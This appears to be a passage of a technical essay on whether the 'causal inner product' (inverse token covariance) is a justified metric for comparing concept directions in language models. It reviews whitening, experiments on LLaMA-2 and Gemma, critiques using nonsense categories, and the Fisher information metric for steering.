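Any M = diag(m,1) with positive m is causal for these two concepts. Under this M, the cosine between (1,0) and (1,1) is √(m/(m+1)), which can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, so the definition does not determine how similar the two vectors are. Yet people mostly use cosines to compare related concepts, which are often not separable.

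### The formula passes the invariance test

The inverse covariance does have an advantage over the dot product, which is that its values do not depend on the coordinates. When the token vectors change from g to Ag + b, the shift b drops out of the covariance, which becomes ACov(g)Aᵀ. By the same cancellation as for the gain-weighted inner product, the new inner product of two directions u and v is

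(Au)·((ACov(g)Aᵀ)⁻¹Av) = u·(Cov(g)⁻¹v).

In the toy model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the covariance is diag(1/4,1/4), so gender and language are orthogonal. Applying the matrix that put their directions at 45 degrees changes the covariance to one with rows (1/2,1/4) and (1/4,1/4). The inverse of this new covariance has rows (4,−4) and (−4,8). Multiplying it by the new language direction (1,1) gives (0,4), whose dot product with the new gender direction (1,0) is 0, so the two directions are again orthogonal under the inner product defined by the inverse covariance.

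An angle under Cov(g)⁻¹ is therefore the same in any two models that have equal outputs and dimension and meet the diversity condition. Requiring this invariance rules out the plain dot product, but it doesn't determine which inner product to use instead, because many others are also invariant. The proof works for any weighting of the tokens, such as by their frequency in text, as long as the weights don't depend on the token vectors. The inner product based on the final gains and the one based on a size penalty are invariant as well.

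### Why count every token equally?

The choice of weights can change an angle a lot. Take the toy model in its original coordinates, with gender along (1,0) and language along (0,1), and compute the inverse covariance in three ways:

| Weighting of the tokens | Cosine between gender and language | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| The four words equally | 0 | 90° |
| Equally, with a fifth token "Queen" that has the same vector as "queen" | 0.17 | 80° |
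| By frequency, with "king" and "reine" at 40 percent each and "queen" and "roi" at 10 percent each | −0.60 | 127° |

Park and colleagues argue against frequency weights because separable concepts may be correlated in natural text for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In the last row, for example, female words are mostly French, and frequency weights make the angle between the two concepts obtuse. The size penalty made the angle acute for the same kind of correlation, so two invariant inner products can give cosines of opposite sign. Uniform weights are safer than frequency weights if separable concepts are to be orthogonal.

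However, a vocabulary isn't a neutral sample of meanings, as the second row shows. Adding one spelling variant moved the angle by 10 degrees, though nothing about gender or language had changed. Park and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 7B, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and whose training text was 90 percent English. The model has no single token for "princess", which its tokenizer splits into "prin" and "cess". Its tokens "bas" and "est" are French words, but they are also pieces of "basalt" and "estuary". Sampling tokens uniformly gives each such fragment the same weight as a common word.

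The assumption can also fail for particular concepts. German capitalises all its nouns, so a capitalised token is more likely to be German than a lower-case one is.

For other purposes, frequency weights seem to work better. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) reports scores on standard sentence-level tasks after whitening word vectors with frequency weights and with uniform weights. Frequency weights scored 66.9 against 52.2 for uniform weights in one set of results, and 66.5 against 56.0 in another. These tasks don't test whether separable concepts come out orthogonal, so the results don't contradict Park and colleagues, but they do suggest that the best weighting depends on what the metric is for.

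### Should separable concepts be orthogonal?

Separability is a fact about words, so one can check it with a dictionary, without looking at any model. A causal inner product makes separable concepts orthogonal by definition, so finding them orthogonal under it adds no information. Whether a specific formula, such as Cov(g)⁻¹, has this property is an empirical question. Yao and colleagues see this as progress, because an explicit metric replaces a vague dispute about geometry with the precise question of which inner product supports the orthogonality.

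Steering doesn't require the orthogonality principle. Under the basis condition, the two conditions on sᵢ determine its direction, whatever the angles between readout directions. Orthogonality provides a shortcut for computing the steering directions and justifies using cosines, which aren't needed if the only goal is to control the output.

The definition requires separable concepts to be orthogonal, but it also allows concepts that aren't separable to be orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* nevertheless takes inner products near zero between concept directions to indicate approximate separability. This inference holds only if concepts that aren't separable would have given clearly different values.

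*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) argues that whitening makes this premise doubtful. Its simplest case is a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, where whitening makes the token vectors orthogonal whatever the model has learned. The effect is easy to picture with four tokens in three dimensions, such as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". If their vectors do not lie in one plane, whitening turns them into the corners of a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are at right angles. The step from "king" to "queen" is then orthogonal to the step from "roi" to "reine", although both stand for gender and should be parallel. This happens even if the steps were almost parallel before whitening, because whitening rescales the vectors to vary equally in every direction, which magnifies the small deviation.

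Real vocabularies are several times larger than the number of dimensions, so the exact result does not apply to them. Golechha and colleagues argue that near-orthogonality still holds, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

### Does a causal inner product exist at all?

The theorem about D makes the strong assumption that a causal inner product exists. At most d nonzero directions can be mutually orthogonal, so if more than d concepts are all separable from one another, no inner product is causal. The toy model has only two dimensions, so a third concept such as capitalisation would rule out a causal inner product if it were separable from both gender and language and had a nonzero readout direction.

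A model with d dimensions can have at most d concepts that can each be steered without affecting the rest, in any coordinates and under any metric. To see why, suppose n mutually separable concepts all have steering directions that meet the two conditions. If a weighted sum of their readout directions is zero, so that c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ = 0, then taking the dot product with the steering direction sₖ leaves cₖ(sₖ·uₖ) = 0. Since sₖ·uₖ is not zero, cₖ = 0 for every k. The readout directions are therefore linearly independent, so n is at most d.

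According to Cain, many networks have more potential features than dimensions. If enough of those features count as mutually separable concepts, an exact causal inner product is impossible. An approximate one is possible because a high-dimensional space can contain many more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions.

There could also be too few separable concepts. The theorem needs d of them, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B, and strict separability is hard to satisfy. Park and colleagues' list includes gender ("actor" to "actress") and past tense ("accept" to "accepted"), but no English verb has separate male and female past-tense forms, so it is unclear whether these two concepts meet the definition. With fewer than d mutually separable concepts, M has more free parameters than the d entries of D.

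Word pairs can also be ambiguous. Golechha and colleagues, and Nguyen and Leng, observe that "king" and "queen" could stand for gender, a change of initial letter from k to q, or neighbouring ranks in a pack of cards. If two separable concepts shared a pair, they would share a readout direction, which would have to be orthogonal to itself. The framework therefore needs someone to decide which concept a pair belongs to. It also leaves out concepts such as truthfulness, which no pair of single tokens expresses.

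### Is there a case for D = I?

Setting D = I means giving all d concepts the same variance over the vocabulary once each readout direction has length 1. The concepts' meanings give no reason for this choice, but two arguments support it, neither of which appears in the works cited here.

One argument for D = I is that Cov(g)⁻¹ is, up to scale, the only invariant inner product that can be computed from the covariance alone. Suppose a rule R takes only the covariance matrix as input, returns a matrix M, and gives the same inner products in all coordinates. Then R(ACov(g)Aᵀ) = A⁻ᵀR(Cov(g))A⁻¹ for every invertible A. If the covariance is the identity and A is a rotation or reflection Q, this becomes R(I) = QR(I)Qᵀ. Only multiples of the identity satisfy that for every Q, so R(I) = cI for some c. Any covariance can be written as BBᵀ, and applying the rule with A = B gives R(BBᵀ) = cB⁻ᵀB⁻¹, which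 is c times the inverse covariance. Any other value of D requires knowing something about the concepts. This makes D = I a natural default, but it doesn't show that the default respects meaning.

The other argument is that D may not be free. Park and colleagues' count uses only d concepts, and further separable pairs would add conditions. In the example with covariance diag(4,1), two more concepts, separable from each other but not from the first two, could have readout directions (1,1) and (4,−1). Orthogonality under M = diag(m₁,m₂) then requires 4m₁ − m₂ = 0, so M must be a multiple of diag(1/4,1), the inverse covariance. If the new directions are (1,1) and (1,−1) instead, orthogonality requires m₁ = m₂. But then the steering directions are also (1,1) and (1,−1), and their readings have a covariance of 4 − 1 = 3 over the vocabulary, which violates the assumption that separable concepts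 are uncorrelated.

The same thing happens in general. For every separable pair u and v, the definition gives u·(Mv) = 0 and the assumption gives u·(MCov(g)Mv) = 0. If there are enough pairs to determine the matrix up to scale, then MCov(g)M = cM, and so M = cCov(g)⁻¹. With that many pairs, the two requirements either select the inverse covariance or contradict each other. Determining the matrix takes at least d(d+1)/2 − 1 separable pairs, about 8.4 million for d = 4,096, and nobody has measured close to that many.

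D = I can also be interpreted using information geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions. Cov(g) is the matrix this approach gives for a context in which all tokens are equally likely.

Park and colleagues concede that the inner product isn't unique, but argue that their conditions exclude most candidates. In 4,096 dimensions, a symmetric matrix has about 8.4 million free parameters, and a full set of mutually separable concepts would reduce that to 4,096. For example, the dot product is a causal inner product only if GGᵀ = I and GᵀCov(g)⁻¹G is diagonal. The readout directions would then lie exactly along the principal components of the token vectors, and there is no obvious reason they should.

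But ruling out candidates requires the concept directions, which Park and colleagues set out to avoid measuring. They did estimate directions for 27 concepts, but even if every pair were separable, that would give 351 conditions on the 8.4 million entries. The derivation therefore makes Cov(g)⁻¹ a reasonable candidate, but whether it comes close to making separable concepts orthogonal in a trained model has to be measured.

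## Do experiments support the causal inner product?

Park and colleagues tested the formula in 2024 on LLaMA-2 7B. Most of their 27 concepts were grammatical, such as changing "accept" to "accepts". Four were changes of language, and one was the change from a common word to a rarer synonym, such as "bad" to "terrible". For each concept, they averaged the token differences across 4 to 63 word pairs.

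They first checked that the differences between paired words for a concept share a direction. They left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences for the rest, and measured how far the left-out difference extended along that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out differences extended much further than the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

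They then computed the inner product of every pair of concept directions under Cov(g)⁻¹, with all directions scaled to length 1. Most values were close to zero. The larger ones formed blocks of related concepts, one for the ten verb concepts and one for the four language concepts. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language concept except French to Spanish. Park and colleagues attributed this to spelling, since French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while English and German each have their own.

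### From "king" to "queen"

For the steering test, they used 15 prompts, such as "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king". They turned each readout direction u into a steering vector Cov(g)⁻¹u and added it to the prompts' context vectors. The gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. The capitalisation vector raised the log-odds of "King" and left those of "queen" almost unchanged, while the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither by much. With a strong enough gender vector, the most likely next word became "queen" after "Long live the" and "woman" after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

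The steering test looks like separate evidence, but most of it repeats the first result. Adding Cov(g)⁻¹u to any context vector changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by

(Cov(g)⁻¹u)·(g(King) − g(king)).

This is the causal inner product of the gender direction with one capitalisation pair. It does not depend on the context, so all 15 prompts must give the same change.

Park and colleagues also checked that the steering vectors of separable concepts give uncorrelated readings over the vocabulary, as their derivation assumes. For steering vectors sᵢ = Cov(g)⁻¹uᵢ, the covariance of two readings is

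sᵢ·(Cov(g)sⱼ) = uᵢ·(Cov(g)⁻¹uⱼ),

which is the same inner product again. Orthogonality, steering that spares other concepts, and uncorrelated readings are therefore one finding, and an explanation of the orthogonality explains all three.

### Why the ordinary dot product works in one model and not another

Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary dot product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under it. The main exception was the concept direction from common to rare words, which had large dot products with many separable concepts. Using Cov(g)⁻¹ instead made these values much smaller. In Gemma-2B, the dot product showed no meaningful pattern, but Cov(g)⁻¹ still worked.

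Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma's origin may be meaningful because the model uses the same vectors for input and output. But moving the origin doesn't change the differences between token vectors, so the origin alone can't explain the result.

A simpler explanation is that the token vectors of the two models are spread out differently. Suppose two word differences are random draws with covariance matrix Σ. Their squared dot product averages tr(Σ²) and their squared lengths average tr(Σ), so a typical cosine is about

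√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ).

The typical cosine is 1/√d if the variance is equal in all d directions, and about 0.5 if one direction has as much variance as all the others together. Whitening makes the variance equal, so it lowers the typical cosine to 1/√d whatever the model has learned.

Nguyen and Leng provide evidence for the LLaMA-2 half of this explanation. They examined the token matrices of the 7B and 13B chat models and found that the singular values, which measure the spread in each direction, fall within a narrow range, so whitening changes little in these models. If the explanation is right, Gemma-2B's token vectors should be spread much less evenly, which anyone with the weights can check.

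### Vectors for categories

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no opposite, so word pairs cannot define them. In a follow-up paper at ICLR 2025, Park and colleagues gave each category its own vector. They worked in whitened coordinates, where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product.

Adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". Its dot product with a word's token vector must therefore be the same for every animal word. All other words must share a different value, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. This gives the vector a length as well as a direction.

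The theory also predicts that the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is orthogonal to the animal vector. This is because mammals are animals, so the animal vector should give the same reading for mammals as for animals in general. The vectors for categories at the same level, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a polytope, which is a tetrahedron for these four.

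Park and colleagues used Gemma and LLaMA-3 to estimate vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested categories. As predicted, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero. Categories with the same parent had similar vectors.

They also steered with the contrast between two parent categories and measured how the log-odds changed for word pairs from the parents and from two of their subcategories. The table gives the mean change and the standard deviation over word pairs.

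| Contrast added | Change for its own word pairs | Contrast within a parent category | Change for those word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The means in the last column are near zero, but the theory requires the log-odds of every individual pair to stay the same. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile typically change by a factor of about three. Adding a random vector of length 1 would have about the same effect. Whitened token vectors have variance 1 in every direction, so adding any vector of length 1 changes the log-odds between two random tokens by an amount with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4.

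### Nonsense categories

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong, Kayal and Schoots, appeared in the same conference's blog post track. They ran Park and colleagues' code on categories that should not have shown the predicted geometry. One set had six groups of emotion words, and another had five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". They also replaced Gemma's token vectors with random, untrained ones. Orthogonality and polytopes appeared in all these cases, and Golechha and colleagues concluded that both results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

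The part of the criticism about polytopes is easy to accept. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and four random points in the 2,048-dimensional space of Gemma-2B's vectors almost never lie in one plane.

For orthogonality, they give an example with six tokens, a to f, in a space with enough dimensions for whitening to make their vectors orthogonal. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes". Let a be the only member of a subcategory of bleggs called "lant". In whitened coordinates, with each token along its own axis, the natural blegg vector is the average of its members, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are orthogonal, as the theory of hierarchical concepts predicts, even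 though the categories are meaningless.

The same happens with categories of any size. Suppose the parent category has n words with orthogonal vectors of length 1. The squared length of their average is 1/n. The dot product of this average with the average of any subset is also 1/n, because each word's vector has dot product 1/n with the parent average. The two values are equal, so the difference between the child and parent averages is orthogonal to the parent average. In Gemma, which has more tokens than dimensions, the result can hold only approximately.

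Steering can also have large effects when the direction has no meaning. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of a token vector averages d. If we take two random groups of n words and steer by a vector of length 1 along the difference between their average vectors, the log-odds between a word in one group and a word in the other change by about √(2d/n). With d = 2,048, this is 4.5 for groups of 200 words and 14 for groups of 20. So the changes of 5 to 14 in the table are not surprising in themselves.

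### The figure and the reply

One figure in the paper on hierarchical concepts plots words in the plane spanned by the animal and mammal vectors, with mammals at the upper right and other words elsewhere. A reader commenting on the forum version of the criticism objected that this was bound to happen, since the mammal words had helped determine both axes. The reader also asked why the plot of nonsense categories should look different, since its axes also come from the plotted words. So the original figure is weak evidence for a semantic hierarchy, and reproducing it with nonsense categories shows only that the plot was a weak test.

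*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made an earlier version of the criticism. It showed words for joy scattered around zero on an axis for sadness, where its authors expected negative values because the two are opposites. Kiho Park, first author of the criticized paper, replied there that the post had never estimated a joy vector. Park estimated both vectors from the post's word lists and found a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the typical cosine of two random directions in 2,048 dimensions. The theory would predict a positive cosine, because joy and sadness are both emotions and their vectors should share a component. The emotion example is therefore the weakest part of the criticism.

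Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and added two controls. One paired each category with a random parent. The cosine between the parent vector p and the step c − p to the child vector c was then far from zero, which Park took as evidence that high dimensions alone don't produce the orthogonality. But the cosine would also be far from zero if p and c were orthogonal. If they were also equally long, it would be −1/√2, or about −0.71.

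In the other, more informative control, Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors, giving each word the vector of a random other word, and the orthogonality remained. This confirms that having all of a child category's words in its parent category is enough to produce orthogonality. They then estimated each category's vector from a random 70 percent of its words, chosen separately for each category. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

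The shuffled result follows from the arithmetic of averages. If the parent has n words, its vector now averages 0.7n of them, so its squared length rises to 1/(0.7n). The expected dot product with the child's vector is still 1/n, so the two no longer cancel. For a parent with twice as many words as the child, the cosine is −0.24.

The real vectors stay near zero because an animal vector estimated from some animals gives similar readings for the others. Park and colleagues also showed this directly, finding that readings for held-out words were near the predicted value and fell to about zero with shuffled vectors. So the model has learned something about animals in general, which the critics' argument cannot explain. But this is a claim that a probe works on new words, and such claims don't need a causal inner product.

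The similarity between categories with the same parent also disappeared after shuffling, so it too reflects learning. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a likely cause: words close together in WordNet's tree also appear near one another more often in text. The paper shows that this pattern alone makes the leading principal components of word2vec vectors separate broad categories first and finer ones later, and finds the same order in Gemma 2B's token vectors. If this is the cause, the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

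### Shared words also produce blocks

The blocks of related concepts in LLaMA-2 look like the best evidence that Cov(g)⁻¹ respects meaning, because a space where everything is orthogonal would have no blocks. But some of them could arise from the word lists. The pairs "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted" both start from the same token. If a, b and c are orthogonal vectors of length 1, then

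(b − a)·(c − a) = a·a = 1,

and both differences have length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. For two concepts with n and m word pairs, of which k start from the same word, the cosine of the averages is k/(2√(nm)). Random vectors would therefore produce a block of verb concepts if the lists overlap enough. Park and colleagues use "accept" in their examples for three of the ten verb concepts.

The language block has the same feature. Under Cov(g)⁻¹, English-to-French overlapped with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, but hardly with German-to-Spanish. If the lists share French words, random vectors would give the same pattern.

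The overlap between capitalisation and language is harder to explain this way. The English-to-French example, "April" to "avril", also changes a capital letter to a lowercase one. The capitalisation example is "always" to "Always". Since these pairs share no words, they can overlap only if the model represents capital letters similarly across different words, which would not happen with random vectors. The agreement between left-out pairs and the average of the rest is also evidence of learning. But neither result shows that separable concepts are orthogonal because of their meanings.

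### Later tests

*When Language Representations Interact* (June 2026) applied the formula to 28 contrasts between eight languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Whitening can cause this, as the paper acknowledges, so it examined which pairs deviated from orthogonality. The deviations matched known relationships between languages, such as closeness within the Germanic or Romance family.

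This is a better test than counting near-zero values, but shared words remain a problem. Spanish and Portuguese spell many words alike, and a word spelt the same in both is a single token with a single vector. Related languages could therefore appear closer even if the token vectors were random. Steering shifted the log-odds in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

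Nguyen and Leng built concept directions from differences between activations, which let them include truthfulness. Whitened and ordinary lengths gave almost the same directions, as one would expect from LLaMA-2's evenly spread token vectors, so the model is poorly suited to comparing the two metrics. They also repeated the king-and-queen experiment. Their directions changed gender and capitalisation as intended, while those from principal component analysis moved the odds the wrong way. This result supports their method of finding directions but doesn't favour a particular inner product.

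*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) cites the causal inner product as background but doesn't test it. Xiong used the models' last hidden states to predict attributes of WordNet concepts, such as whether an animal can fly. On animals, a probe that corrects for the covariance within each class scored 83 out of 100 in Gemma-7B, against 50 for a simpler method based on averages and 45 for random directions. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probe scored 82 and the simpler method 64. Correcting for covariance helped, but the probe uses the covariance of hidden states within a class, while the causal inner product uses the covariance of the token vectors.

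All the tests of the formula itself need concepts that single tokens can express, which excludes cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out this limit for the work on hierarchies.

### An experiment that could decide

The shuffling control would also work for the 27 concepts. One would shuffle the token vectors many times and recompute all the inner products after each shuffle. Shuffling changes neither the covariance matrix nor the overlap between word lists, so any consistent difference between the shuffled and real values must come from what the model has learned about particular words.

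To turn this into a test of the metric, researchers would have to decide in advance which pairs of concepts are separable and which are related, and build the two directions in each pair from word lists that don't overlap. They would then compare Cov(g)⁻¹ with the ordinary dot product and with versions that weight tokens by frequency, judging each against its own shuffled baseline. This would support the formula if it distinguished related pairs from separable ones better than the alternatives did. Near-zero values for the separable pairs would not be enough, because shuffled vectors also produce them.

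Steering allows a more direct test, because the theory predicts that Cov(g)⁻¹u points the same way as the change in the context vector when only the concept changes. One could average that change over many matched prompts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", measure its effect on the log-odds of words outside the lists, and check whether Cov(g)⁻¹u predicts those effects better than steering vectors derived from other metrics. Cov(g)⁻¹u could fail this test, because it is computed from token vectors alone. Nguyen and Leng already have such directions for gender, capitalisation and French to Spanish, though they took them from single words instead of matched sentences.

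## Are other proposed metrics better justified?

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to Cov(g)⁻¹, and it helps to judge them all by the same four demands:

1. **Invariance.** The metric gives the same values in any two models with the same outputs, whatever matrix A relates their vectors.
2. **Uniqueness.** Its axioms leave only one inner product, apart from overall scale.
3. **Independent support.** There are reasons to accept the axioms other than the convenience of the result.
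4. **Predictive success.** It predicts something better than random vectors or a rival metric would.

Invariance is easy to achieve and does little by itself to justify a metric. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) points out that we could set the distance between any two different points to 1. That rule is the same in all coordinates, but it is useless. The causal inner product with D = I is also invariant, but it fails the second demand because its axioms don't determine D.

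### Whitening the context vectors

Cain recommends whitening a layer's hidden vectors before comparing them, and calls the result a canonical choice of coordinates. At the last layer, this means choosing a collection of texts, computing the covariance matrix Σ of their context vectors, and defining the squared length of a displacement s as s·(Σ⁻¹s).

An inner product on displacements also determines one on readouts, such as probes and token differences. If the inner product of two displacements s and t is s·(Kt), each readout u corresponds to the displacement K⁻¹u. We can then define the inner product of two readouts u and v as that of their corresponding displacements, which is u·(K⁻¹v). This is the dual inner product. For whitening, K is Σ⁻¹, so the dual is u·(Σv).

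This passes the first demand. The transformation f → A⁻ᵀf turns Σ into A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹, and

(Au)·(A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹Av) = u·(Σv).

Cain's formula averages the products of hidden vectors without first subtracting their mean. If the model has an output bias, the origin of the context vectors is arbitrary, so only the centred version is invariant.

When u and v are token differences, u·(Σv) is the covariance of two log-odds across the texts, and the cosine is their correlation. Suppose the toy model's texts are split equally among the context vectors (1,1), (−1,−1), (1,−1) and (−1,1). Gender and language are then uncorrelated, so their directions are at 90 degrees. If the same model is used with texts where (1,1) and (−1,−1) each make up 40 percent and the other two each make up 10 percent, the correlation is 0.6 and the angle is 53 degrees.

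Even if the training text is the collection used, the angle would still describe which concepts occur together, which Park and colleagues wanted to exclude. It is the right quantity for asking whether two probes will agree on a given set of texts, but not for asking whether a model can vary two concepts separately. The training text may still seem the natural collection to use. *Zipfian Whitening* notes, in a related point about averages, that vectors taken from running text already appear as often as people use the words, whereas a vocabulary lists each word once.

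Cain's experiment doesn't test the metric either, because it confirms a result that whitening guarantees: every variance of the digits network's whitened vectors is 1, to within a few millionths. Whitening also doesn't single out a set of coordinates, because whitened vectors stay white when we rotate them.

### Measuring a displacement by how much the output changes

We can instead measure a displacement by how much it changes the model's predictions, without considering the spread of the vectors. This leads to the Fisher information metric, a standard tool in statistics. For a softmax model, the derivation takes a few lines.

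Add a small vector δ to the context vector f(x). The score of each token y rises by δ·g(y), and the softmax denominator grows by the factor Σ p(y|x) exp(δ·g(y)). The log-probability of y therefore rises by δ·g(y) minus the logarithm of that factor. Let ḡ be the average token vector under the original probabilities p(y|x). Averaging the fall in log-probability over those probabilities gives the KL divergence between the old and new predictions:

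KL = log Σ p(y|x) exp(δ·g(y)) − δ·ḡ = log Σ p(y|x) exp(δ·(g(y) − ḡ)).

For small z, exp(z) is about 1 + z + z²/2. The terms in z average to zero, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ Σ p(y|x) (δ·(g(y) − ḡ))² = ½ δ·(H(x)δ).

H(x) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with each token weighted by its probability in that context. Under the Fisher metric, the squared length of δ is δ·(H(x)δ), which is invariant for the same reason as the other covariance formulas.

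In the toy model, H is diag(0.105, 0.197) for the context vector (2,1). Adding (0.5,0) to this vector changes the output by a divergence of only 0.012, because female words are already very likely. Adding it to the context vector (0,1), where female and male words are equally likely, changes the output by 0.031. The approximation gives 0.013 and 0.031 for these two divergences.

### Chentsov's uniqueness theorem

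KL divergence is only one way to compare two distributions, so using it to determine the metric needs a justification. The usual one is Chentsov's theorem, by which the Fisher metric is the only metric on statistical models, up to scale, that is invariant under sufficient statistics (summarised in Dowty, 2017, *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*).

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that loses no information about which distribution in a family produced them. Suppose we split the token "queen" into two tokens and toss a coin each time to decide which one to print. We learn nothing more about the model's prediction from seeing which of the two was printed, so merging them is a sufficient statistic. Chentsov's axiom requires that such a split leave all lengths and angles unchanged. H(x) satisfies it because the two tokens have the same vector and split the original token's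 probability between them.

This axiom has good independent support because it concerns information, not the geometry anyone hopes to find. The original theorem covers distributions over finitely many outcomes, such as the tokens in a vocabulary. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) notes that Chentsov defined the metric only where every probability is positive, which is always true of softmax probabilities. However, the theorem also requires a metric on every finite statistical model at once, and Dowty points out that one particular family could still have another natural metric.

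Dowty closes much of this gap for exponential families, which include a softmax layer with fixed token vectors. Dowty's theorem needs a metric only on the family and on those derived from it by drawing several independent samples. It assumes that drawing n samples multiplies squared lengths by n, that the family's own sufficient statistics preserve lengths, and that lengths satisfy a weak continuity condition. For a softmax layer, the relevant statistic is the token vector g(y). These vectors must not all lie in one hyperplane, which is the token half of the diversity condition.

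The theorem fixes the metric at each distribution, but a language model produces a different distribution for each context. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) studies tables of such conditional distributions. It considers certain embeddings of one table into another and finds that no metric on the tables is invariant under all of them. Comparing or combining contexts therefore requires a further choice.

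### How the Fisher metric relates to D = I

If the model assigns every token the same probability, the weights in H(x) are equal and H(x) = Cov(g). The dual inner product on readouts is then u·(Cov(g)⁻¹v), which is the causal inner product Park and colleagues obtained by setting D = I.

There is no reason to expect a trained model to give all tokens equal scores, and many models cannot. If the scores are equal, f(x) has dot product zero with every token difference, which under the diversity condition happens only when f(x) = 0. But if a model ends in RMS normalisation and has no output bias, its context vectors lie on an ellipsoid around the origin, so f(x) is never zero. The causal inner product then uses the Fisher metric at a context vector that no text can produce.

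Chentsov's theorem doesn't support this choice of point. Splitting "queen" in two leaves the Fisher metric unchanged at every distribution, but it changes which distribution is uniform, because "queen" now counts twice. This is why adding the spelling variant "Queen" to the toy vocabulary changed the angle between gender and language under uniform weights.

Evaluating the metric at the model's actual predictions avoids this problem, but the angle between two directions then depends on the context. In the five-token vocabulary with "Queen", the angle between the gender and language readouts is 80 degrees when all tokens are equally likely and 85 degrees for the context vector (2,1). Anyone claiming that two concept directions are orthogonal would have to specify in which contexts.

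Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, use overall word frequencies as the reference point instead, which makes H the frequency-weighted covariance of the output vectors. Their theory predicts that a word's squared length under this metric is about twice the KL divergence between the words that occur near it and words in general. They tested this on 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. With the reference vector estimated from "the", "of" and "and", the fitted slope was 0.909, close to the predicted 1. Ordinary squared length had a slope of only 0.048, but it also followed the divergence closely, accounting for 83 percent of the variation among common words, so in that model the metric mainly corrected the scale.

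*Natural Alpha Embeddings* (2019) defines the cosine between two words relative to a reference distribution, which makes the dependence explicit. The choice of distribution can change angles a great deal, as it did in the toy model with uniform and frequency weights.

Averaging H(x) over many texts gives another inner product. Taking the covariance of the token vectors under the average prediction is also a natural way to get one metric from many contexts. By the law of total covariance, this covariance equals the average of H(x) plus the covariance of ḡ across texts, so the two metrics differ whenever different texts lead to different predictions.

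### Steering with the Fisher metric

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues use the metric of the current context instead of a fixed one. Given a probe w, ordinary steering adds w itself to the context vector. Their method, dual steering, takes small steps Δ that solve

H(x)Δ = εw,

where ε sets the step size, and recomputes H after each step. This turns the probe into a displacement correctly, and each step moves the average predicted token vector ḡ along w. They prove that, among all context vectors with a given probe score, the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original lies on this path. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else in the output, dual steering changes the rest as little as possible.

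The experiments tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, changing verb forms and switching English to French, and on the image-text model MetaCLIP-2, changing concepts such as dog to cat. For a prompt ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering towards the third person moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering eventually produced the same shift, but before that it gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to". Dual steering also changed unrelated outputs less on average.

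Part of this advantage comes from converting probe-like directions into displacements. They also tried the average difference between context vectors such as those for "He is the" and "She is the". That difference is already a displacement, so adding it needs no metric. For several concepts, ordinary steering with it also kept the divergence of unrelated outputs low, although the ranking of unrelated words could still shift. The comparison was with ordinary steering, so it doesn't show that a metric for each context works better than a fixed one such as Cov(g)⁻¹.

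The equation for the gender step also has no usable solution when the model gives almost all its probability to "father" and "uncle", because H(x) then contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother". Park and colleagues therefore replace H with H + αI, with a small α. But the identity matrix I is the ordinary dot product, so adding it brings back the dependence on coordinates. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports that the steering direction stayed the same to within 10⁻¹² when the added term changed along with the coordinates, but changed substantially when Picozzi reset the term to the identity in the new coordinates. At the last layer, adding αCov(g) instead would keep the method invariant.

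### Distances that survive a change of coordinates

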